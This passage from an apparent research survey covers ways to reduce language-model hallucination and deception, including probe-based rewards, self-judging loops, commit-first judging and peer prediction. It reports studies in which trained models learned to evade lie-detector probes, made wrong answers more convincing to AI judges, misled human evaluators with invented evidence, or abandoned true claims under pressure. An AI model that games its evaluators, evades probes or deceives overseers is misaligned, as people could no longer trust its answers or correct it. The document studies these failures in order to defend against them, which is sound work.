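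| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With replies inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims those replies resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Without the probes, the trained model would keep only the first 10 points. It made about 63 claims per answer, as many as the original model, so those points did not come from making fewer claims.

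The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations comes from how inserted replies affect the rest of the answer. After withdrawing an early error, the model is less likely to base further claims on it, and seeing its own corrections may also make it more careful. Much of this effect doesn't require RLFR training. When the original model used the same probes and inserted one reply per flagged claim, hallucinations fell by about 31%. With the trained model, they fell by about 57% under the same conditions. Choosing from 32 replies added only about one percentage point.

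The final 13 points are a net figure. The inserted replies resolved about 3.1 unsupported claims per answer but also wrongly retracted or changed 0.9 true claims.

Prasad and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the graded replies. This reduced hallucinations by 39% with the probes running, but without them the fine-tuned model hallucinated as much as the original. That result comes from a single run.

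### Cost and comparison with self-judging

Over the first 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,818 to run. Having Gemini grade the same 9.8 million replies would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times as much.

This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 replies. If each request used one search at the same price, the search fees would be about $58,000. With these fees included, RLFR would be between five and six times cheaper than Gemini for a single training run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

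Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's ratings of its own replies. The untrained Gemma resolved 17% of the correctly flagged claims when it wrote one reply to each. When it wrote 256 replies and rated them from 1 to 10, its highest-rated replies resolved 22%. When the probes chose from the same 256, the chosen replies resolved 34%. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain information about its replies that its ratings don't reflect. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma had only a prompt for its ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of reading activations.

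In an earlier version of the project, they trained a policy on Gemma's own ratings, much as Greenblatt had proposed, and it hallucinated more than before. They think this happened because Gemma was poor at telling good replies from bad ones, but the experiment was too expensive to repeat with the final method.

### Why the reward probes read a frozen model

If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model can raise its reward by changing what it writes or by changing how it represents the same text internally. The second change leaves any false claims in the text and makes the probe useless.

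RLFR gives the policy's text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and runs the reward probes on that copy's activations. The reward therefore depends only on the text, and the policy can't raise it by changing its own activations without changing what it writes. But the policy can still learn wording that produces favourable activations in the frozen copy, just as it could learn to fool any other fixed judge that reads text.

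Prasad and colleagues checked whether the policy was fooling the probes. They used Gemini, which had no part in the reward during training, to judge the replies. The share of correctly flagged claims resolved by a single reply rose from 17% to 52%, which should not have happened if the policy had only been fooling the probes. Gemini rated the trained model's answers above the original's in 50.9% of comparisons. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was 2 points, on MMLU. The reward probes also selected equally good replies whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's, so they remained usable for monitoring after training.

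The main weakness of these checks is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, using the same prompts. If the policy had learned to exploit one of Gemini's errors, the gain would look real. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but report no error rate. They also acknowledge that with further training, the policy might eventually find it easier to evade the probes than to improve.

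The full results also show that training made the model more likely to abandon true claims that the probes flagged by mistake. The original model maintained such claims in about 29% to 44% of cases, depending on the run, while the trained model almost never did. The reward gives no credit for defending a true claim, so the model learned to back down whenever a claim was flagged. In one answer, it corrected a detail about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, and later claimed not to know of any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. About 3% of answers went wrong in a similar way.

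### Honesty or evasion

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a model has a strong incentive to fool a probe. They built 65,000 examples in which an assistant has background information and can answer a question truthfully or deceptively. In one example, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and in the deceptive answer the assistant tells the chief financial officer that nothing unusual has happened. They counted an answer as deceptive if the information in the conversation contradicted it.

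They trained a linear probe to detect deceptive answers and used its verdicts to simulate human preferences. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share $d$ of lies, the expected value of an average lie is

$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d$$

This is greater than 1 only if $d$ is below one third, but Llama 3.1 8B trained with GRPO became overwhelmingly deceptive whenever the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies. When the probe caught 57% of lies, the trained model lied in 93% of its answers. GRPO let the model try many answers and reinforced the ones that escaped detection, so its lies were harder to detect than average.

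The probe read the original model's activations, as in RLFR, so the policy evaded it only by changing its wording. With a very weak penalty for drifting from the reference model, every answer followed a template that began by promising caution and citing "initial reports". A stronger penalty prevented most of the deception even with a probe that caught only about 70% of lies. A more accurate probe also helped, and when it caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive.

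DPO was safer than GRPO, with deception rates below 25% for realistic probes. It trains on a fixed pair of answers to each question, so the model can't learn by trial and error which lies succeed. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also used DPO, with a probe choosing the preferred and rejected answers. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and new probes could still detect toxicity afterwards. This was a single run with a 1-billion-parameter model, and toxicity is easier to recognise from the text than falsehood is.

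Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded undetected lies more than the truth, whereas RLFR has no separate reward for falsehood, so these results don't mean that RLFR's policy is secretly deceptive. However, a false correction that the probe wrongly scores as good earns the same reward as a true one, so RLFR also depends on the probe's accuracy and on limits to how far the policy can drift.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took the riskier approach of reading the activations of the model being trained and adjusting them directly to satisfy the probe. In experiments on harmful requests, a probe that stayed fixed during training soon became useless because the model satisfied it completely while still giving harmful answers. Updating the probe after every training step, using the model's current activations, made the answers much less harmful.

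The same method with updated probes made Qwen3-14B more honest. On 100 prompts from MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several. For example, the original model agreed to write an article claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, while the trained model objected that the dinosaur did exist. New probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The reported gains may be somewhat too high, because they come from the training checkpoints that scored best on MASK. MASK also measures honesty rather than truthfulness, so a model loses no points for repeating a misconception it believes.

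## When training makes errors more convincing to the evaluator

Judges, claim checkers and probes all accept some wrong answers, so a policy can raise its reward without getting more answers right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used stored answers, hidden from both the policy and the judge, to measure how much this happened in a self-play loop much like Greenblatt's.

### What makes up a pass rate

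A judge's pass rate $P$ is the share of answers it accepts. It depends on the policy's accuracy $a$, the judge's true-positive rate $t$ (the share of correct answers it accepts) and its false-positive rate $f$:

$$P = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Before training, Zhou's main model had an accuracy of 0.209, and the judge had a true-positive rate of 0.964 and a false-positive rate of 0.651. This gives

$$P = 0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$$

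The judge therefore passed 72% of the answers when only 21% were correct. Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the judge-truth gap:

$$P - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. Here the gap is 0.515 − 0.008, or about 0.51. Since $f$ can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, the gap can't exceed $1-a$. A judge can overcount only by accepting wrong answers, so a policy that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.10, however poor the judge. This bound follows from the definitions, so it isn't falsifiable, although Zhou calls it that. Experiments can show how close training comes to it.

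### Training Qwen3 on its own verdicts

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It had two rounds, each with three steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model reads each answer and its working, without a key, and scores the final answer from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. DPO trains the policy on pairs of answers to the same question, with an accepted answer as the preferred one and a rejected answer as the other.

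Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step thinking and made it reply in a short fixed format. This kept its accuracy low and left many errors for training to act on. After training, Zhou used exact match to count the correct answers on 1,319 test questions.

Over three runs, the pass rate rose from 0.716 to an average of 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between them reached 0.735, close to its ceiling of about 0.80. In the run Zhou describes in most detail, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers before training and 90.6% afterwards.

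This probably happened because most training pairs contained two wrong answers. Before training, about 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, as were 97% of those it rejected. From pairs of wrong answers, DPO could teach the policy only what made one error more acceptable to the judge than the other. The wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average and had a clean structure but faulty arithmetic, so length and formatting alone don't explain the effect.

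In a control experiment, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but chose the preferred answers by exact match instead of the judge's verdicts. The judge's pass rate stayed level and accuracy rose by 3 points, whereas training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy unchanged. The verdicts therefore caused the inflation, not DPO itself. But even perfect verdicts improved accuracy very little in such a short training run, so the judge-trained model had little room to improve.

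### Why the pass rate can't reveal the problem

A developer who saw only the pass rate could easily mistake the increase for progress. If the judge's two error rates had stayed the same, a pass rate of 0.938 would have meant an accuracy of

$$\frac{0.938 - 0.651}{0.964 - 0.651} \approx 0.92$$

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The training record contains the prompts, the responses, the verdicts and anything computed from them. None of these depends on which accepted responses are wrong, so even a complete record would look the same if all of them were right. The paper proves that no method using only this record can reliably detect the errors, or be guaranteed to reduce them without also making correct responses less likely.

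Moya and colleagues also show how accepted errors can reinforce themselves. As these errors make up more of the accepted responses, they contribute more to each update, which can increase their share further. Whether their share grows also depends on whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour the errors too.

Their solution is to check whether some of the accepted responses are really correct and use the results to adjust the updates. In an experiment with a language model, this partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased correctness. A developer who lacks an answer key for most questions can collect a small set of questions with known answers and keep it out of training, as Zhou did. Such a set can reveal inflation on questions like those it contains, but not on subjects it leaves out.

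### How often inflation occurs

Zhou's other experiments show much smaller gaps when the policy is usually right:

| Model and test | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, thinking off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, thinking off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus, thinking on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

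The negative gap on TruthfulQA means the judge rejected more true answers than it accepted false ones. TruthfulQA was the study's only test of factual truthfulness, and it showed no inflation. But an accuracy of 0.89 left little room for inflation, so the result doesn't show that judges are harder to fool about facts.

The effect also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose in three runs, from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, with no significant change in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B than with Qwen, probably because Llama was a stricter judge and initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

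There was also no consistent warning sign in the text. In the three inflated Gemma runs, answers became longer, and 40% to 44% of them reached the length limit, compared with 14% before training. But Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter.

The largest gap therefore comes from a single researcher's preprint, which used a setup designed to allow one. Kenton and colleagues provide some independent support for the general effect, since their policy also learned to mislead its judge when there was no critic.

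### Other judges and ensembles

If the policy had learned to exploit quirks specific to its own judge, a different judge should catch the errors. Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B policy's answers from before and after training to several judges that were not used in training. Discrimination in this table is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so 0 means the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

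| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 0.311 → 0.086 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. The increase was smallest for Llama, but its ability to distinguish correct from wrong answers still fell sharply, partly because it also accepted fewer correct answers. Its true-positive rate (the sum of the two columns) fell from 75% to 65%.

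The last row shows an ensemble that accepts an answer only if all three judges do. It accepted 55.2% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama alone. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, but that explains only part of the failure. Three independent judges with the same false-positive rates would still have unanimously accepted 47%, because each judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

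Zhou argues that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If a more plausible answer is more likely to win each judge's vote, it is also more likely to pass, whether the rule requires one vote, a majority or all of them. The results of training against the ensemble supported this explanation. True accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that was not part of the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

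Judges also share errors when no policy has trained against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two responses, and measured how strongly their errors correlated. For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.206, so their votes reduce statistical uncertainty about as much as votes from 3.5 independent judges would. The 3.5 figure does not measure how accurate a majority vote will be.

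More accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than a single judge.

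Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel more independent but did not produce the most accurate verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three frontier judges from different companies were still more accurate.

### Making the judge answer first

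Suppose three pens cost $2, and a policy outputs that twelve pens cost $6 because 12 ÷ 3 = 4 and 4 + 2 = 6. A judge may follow the tidy working and miss that the second step should multiply instead of add. In commit-first judging, the judge must write its own answer before comparing, and it accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. If the judge writes $8, it rejects the policy's answer of $6.

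On a 128-question subset, the ordinary Qwen3-4B judge accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Telling the judge to solve the problem first and reject when uncertain lowered this only to 71.9%. Commit-first judging lowered it to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. That 1.2% is only about one wrong answer, but in a related test on all 1,319 questions, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

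Independence explains why this works. If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the questions that the policy got wrong:

$$f \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked independently, so the limit is 0.07. A false-positive rate of 0.719 is ten times higher, which means that the policy's answer must have influenced the verdict. Commit-first judging did much better than the limit, since two independent mistakes rarely produce the same number.

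Zhou attributes the improvement to the commitment alone, but being able to write more may also have helped the judge. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words). In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems without seeing the proposed answer could write up to 2,048 tokens and had reasoning switched on.

Zhou also used these independent solutions as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the inflation disappeared. But the policy's accuracy stayed roughly level.

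Like scoring against a key by exact match, it also needs short answers, such as numbers or dates.

### Judges that can't solve the problem

A judge that grades answers by solving each problem itself is only as reliable as its own solutions. Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge selected the one it rated highest, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. The experiment involved no training, but selecting from many attempts also favours errors that the judge rates highly. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between its scores and the test results grew from 0.20 with one attempt to 0.59 with sixteen, while the share of selected programs that worked hardly changed.

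In the commit-first version, the judge had to sketch its own solution before scoring. This reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.38 to 0.23 but increased it for Qwen3-1.7B from 0.59 to 0.64. The smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong, which made them a poor standard for comparison. The gap remained substantial even for the larger model, because programs have no single answer to match and scoring them still required judgement.

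*Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that judges performed better with their own answer as a reference when that answer was right, and worse when it was wrong.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe this mathematically. They treat a judge without a key as a hidden solver that accepts an answer if it would have reached the same one. Let $c$ be the probability that the judge's own answer is correct, and $\rho$ the probability that it matches the policy's answer when the policy is wrong. The judge's AUROC is then

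$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + c - \rho)$$

The judge is useful only if $c$ is greater than $\rho$. On a question with four options, a judge that picks at random has $c = \rho = 0.25$ and an AUROC of 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that judges performed at chance on research mathematics, where they could solve few problems, but gave a usable signal on factual questions and graduate-level science.

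A judge's ability to solve a problem helps only if it does so when judging. With $c = 0.93$ and few matching errors, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.96 for Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge, but the judge's ordinary verdicts after training had an AUROC of only 0.53. Commit-first judging makes the judge behave more like the solver in the formula, but it can't raise $c$ beyond the judge's ability to solve the problems.

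### When people are the evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether training could have the same effect on people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model to predict human judgements and then trains the policy to score well with it. They trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about the stories in QuALITY and argue for its answers, and a coding model that earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten to judge a program.

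| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted | People's overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Their arguments became more consistent and used invented evidence more convincingly. Their faulty programs became harder to read while passing human-written tests. As in Zhou's control, a model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness became more accurate. It also misled people far less often when it was wrong.

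A later attempt to reproduce the training casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the story. The policy usually couldn't learn the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the policy could improve little except its persuasiveness.

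Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, but gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance. They don't count this last result as reward hacking because accuracy did not fall while the reward rose. By that definition, Zhou's main result would hardly count either, since accuracy there was also nearly flat.

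Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many developers also shorten their training text, and that hiding the story simulates evaluators who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes some real situations, but in their original paper they presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions.

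The replication covered one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people, so the original finding that people accepted more wrong answers still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The finding is best read as evidence about training in which neither the policy nor the reward has access to the truth.

RLHF may also mislead people without adding false statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after consulting an assistant in a marketplace. It reports that paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) did more harm after RLHF than before. A claim checker that scores each statement separately could miss paltering.

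### Obscure facts

In Zhou's main experiment, the policy made errors because it could not reason at length, and a judge that could caught them. Reasoning gives a judge much less advantage in checking an obscure fact, such as the year a minor chemist died.

Suppose the policy and judge are copies of one model that has firmly learned the wrong year, 1905, for William Crookes's death. The commit-first judge writes "1905", accepts the policy's false answer and would reject the correct one, 1919. In the formula above, $c$ is 0 and $\rho$ is 1, so the AUROC is 0 and the false answer always gets the higher reward. The stable errors that Tan and colleagues counted, which a model repeats in every sample, would all pass this kind of check.

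If the model hasn't learned when Crookes died, its guesses are more likely to vary. The policy might answer 1905 and the judge 1911, so the judge would reject the false answer. Commit-first judging can therefore penalise guessing even when the judge can't answer correctly. But the judge would also reject the correct year, 1919. A judge that can correctly answer only 30% of a set of obscure questions would reject about 70% of the policy's true answers, and training might make the policy stop stating facts that the judge hasn't learned.

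Even a judge from another company, which may know different facts, tends to make many of the same errors as the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on an exam with four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

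Suppose a judge knows 30% of the answers and repeats the policy's error 60% of the time when both are wrong. Then $\rho$ is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, and the AUROC is 0.44, slightly worse than chance. If that 60% falls to 20%, the AUROC rises to 0.58. Open questions have many more possible wrong answers than exam questions, so the lower rate may be more realistic for guesses, but a popular misconception could easily produce the higher one.

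Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge can't credit a correct answer if it would have answered differently. In principle, it could write "I don't know" and withhold its verdict, which would protect true answers that it doesn't know. It could also look the fact up before committing to an answer, which could correct a misconception it shares with the policy. Zhou's experiments didn't test either method.

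## Scoring answers by how well models predict one another

A judge that doesn't know a subject can't reliably tell whether an answer about it is right. Peer prediction gives the judge the easier task of measuring how much one answer helps it predict someone else's answer to the same question. The idea comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by behaving as the designer wants. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 to reward people for honest feedback that nobody could check. If two people have examined the same thing, each one's honest report gives some information about what the other will say.

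### Two informants and one fact

Suppose half of all new treatments work, and two informants each read a different study of the same treatment. Each study is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each informant then reports "works" or "doesn't work".

One could pay two informants a dollar whenever they agree. Honest informants are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they would earn 68 cents on average. If they both said "works" without reading anything, they would earn the full dollar every time.

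A peer-prediction score uses a third party, who predicts the second informant's report $b$ before and after seeing the first informant's report $a$. The first informant's score is

$$\log P(b \mid a) - \log P(b)$$

When both informants report honestly, the third party gives the second report a 50% chance of being either answer, then raises the chance of a match to 68% after seeing the first report. The score is log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, when the reports match, and log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, when they don't. If both informants always say "works", the third party is certain of the second report from the start, so the first report doesn't change its prediction and the score is 0.

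| What the informants do | Average agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Both always say "works" | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "works" | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| One is honest, the other reverses every report | 0.32 | −0.21 |

The last two rows show the dishonest informant's scores when the third party still expects honesty. But if both informants reversed every report and the third party learned to expect this, the informants would earn 0.07 again, because reversed reports are as informative about each other as honest ones.

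### Sources, targets and experts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this method to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Each takes a turn as the source, whose answer receives the score, and as the target, whose answer is to be predicted. A separate model called the expert makes the predictions, but despite its name it can be small and know little about the subject. With participants' answers $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and experts $1, \dots, m$, the score of source $s$ is

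$$S_s = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\Big]$$

The expert first sees three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, which show it how the two tend to respond. It then sees the new question and the source's answer. The program measures the probability the expert gives, word by word, to the target's actual answer, rather than having the expert write a prediction. A second pass leaves out the source's answers, and the score is the difference between the two log-probabilities.

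In one example, three participants answer a question about when a rule of evidence in American law does not apply. One of them, Eve, answers with nonsense about a "mind-reading specialist". The expert gives another participant's answer a log-probability of −309.0 without Eve's answer and −325.4 with it, so Eve loses 16.4 points. Her total is −16.7, while the other two participants score 34.9 and 33.8.

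Qiu and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one and train on the pairs with DPO.

### What the incentive theorems assume

The first theorem in the paper extends a 2023 result by Schoenebeck and Yu. It assumes each participant has a private answer, and that all participants and experts hold the same beliefs about how those answers are related, such as how likely one participant is to say 1919 if another says 1905. It also assumes the experts update these beliefs perfectly. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, meaning no participant can raise its expected score by changing only its own reports. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score.

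The proof uses the fact that an honest participant's average score is the mutual information between its private answer and the others' answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Altering an answer by a fixed rule can lower the mutual information but can't raise it.

The theorem implies truthfulness only to the extent that the participants' beliefs are true, because a model that sincerely but wrongly gives 1905 as the year of William Crookes's death still counts as honest.

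The second theorem drops the assumption of identical beliefs. Participants' and experts' beliefs can differ by a limited amount, provided that they are independent draws from the same population. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be close to an equilibrium, meaning that a participant could gain only a little by being dishonest.

Neither theorem covers collusion or shows that training will reach the honest equilibrium. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* studies participants that adjust their strategies over many rounds. It proves that they aren't guaranteed to become truthful even if their learning algorithms meet a standard requirement, which is to eventually do about as well as the best fixed strategy.

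### Repairing a model trained to deceive

To test peer prediction as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter model worse by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth of the model's size and had no special training for the task.

The questions came from a collection of 37,079 on 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. Qiu and colleagues used the stored answers only to measure accuracy, which was 50.8% for the original model.

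| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after peer-prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

By these figures, the training recovered between half and 60% of the lost truthfulness, though Qiu and colleagues say it recovered most of it. Accuracy had levelled off by the end, so more of the same training would probably not have recovered the rest. But peer prediction with the tiny expert did better than training on a judge's ratings, even when the judge was the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B.

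The damaged model probably retained many of the answers it had learned to misstate. Some participants also had instructions to deceive, so a training pair could contrast an honest answer with a deliberately false one. Qiu and colleagues mention that the same training had little effect on models that nobody had trained to deceive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that peer prediction can make a dishonest model more honest, but not that it can correct a model's sincere mistakes.

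### Weak experts and strong deceivers

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive answers without any training. The participants in each test were copies of one model, some prompted to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters and the participants from 2 billion to 27 billion.

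When the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than a judge, the judge's ratings predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing it to a courtroom. A juror who can work out the facts alone gains little from an informant, but one who can't has to rely on the testimony, so an honest informant improves that juror's predictions a great deal and a dishonest one does more damage. Similarly, a weak expert depends more on the source's answer, which widens the gap between the scores for honest and deceptive answers.

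The trend isn't smooth, however. For Qwen2.5-7B participants, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion and 74% when it had 7 billion.

Correctness is harder to detect than deception. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's rating |
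|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these correlations are low, partly because an answer can only be right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. But with the largest expert, peer prediction tended to give wrong answers higher scores than correct ones. A developer therefore has to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, even though the scores themselves can be computed without them.

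The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The last figure may rest on few data points. If it holds up, peer prediction would be misleading on general-knowledge questions, which are the closest to everyday factual truthfulness.

### The consensus game

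An earlier method did reward agreement, but only to choose between answers, without training the model. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *The Consensus Game* that a language model may write one answer to a question and then judge a different one to be correct. They tried to reconcile the two by having the model play a game against itself.

A coin flip determines whether the generator, the role that picks an answer, must give a correct or an incorrect one. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

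Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. The two roles get the maximum score if "Honolulu" means correct and "Nairobi" means incorrect, but they score just as highly if those meanings are reversed. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each role for moving away from the model's initial probabilities. Their system adjusts the roles' probabilities over 5,000 rounds until they roughly agree, without changing the model's parameters, and then chooses the answer the roles rank highest.

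With LLaMA-13B, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 61.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 41.7% to 45.1% on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, the generator scored 39.8% after the game, compared with 33.1% for the model's most probable answer. However, ranking the answers by the discriminator's initial verdicts gave 39.1%, and the 0.7-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The score measured only whether an answer shared more wording with the true reference answers than with the false ones.

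The game can help when the model's two ways of answering disagree and one of them is right. If the model both writes and approves the same misconception, the penalty preserves the misconception.

### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, object that the consensus game can pay a discriminator to approve an answer it considers false. Their own game uses several discriminators, built from different models, and scores them against one another:

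1. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers a batch of questions.
2. Three discriminators of similar size, one from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, separately label each answer correct or incorrect.
3. Each discriminator receives a payment based on how its labels relate to the others', then shifts its probabilities toward labels that earn more.
4. The majority label becomes the verdict, and the generator shifts toward answers that match it.

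They ran the game for ten rounds on batches of eight questions. As in the consensus game, no model's parameters change.

To calculate the payment for a pair of discriminators, the system splits the batch into two halves and counts each combination of labels in a two-by-two table. It then multiplies the determinants of the two tables. Suppose two discriminators agree on all eight answers, calling two correct and two incorrect in each half. The payment is

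$$\det\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\cdot\det\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = 4 \times 4 = 16$$

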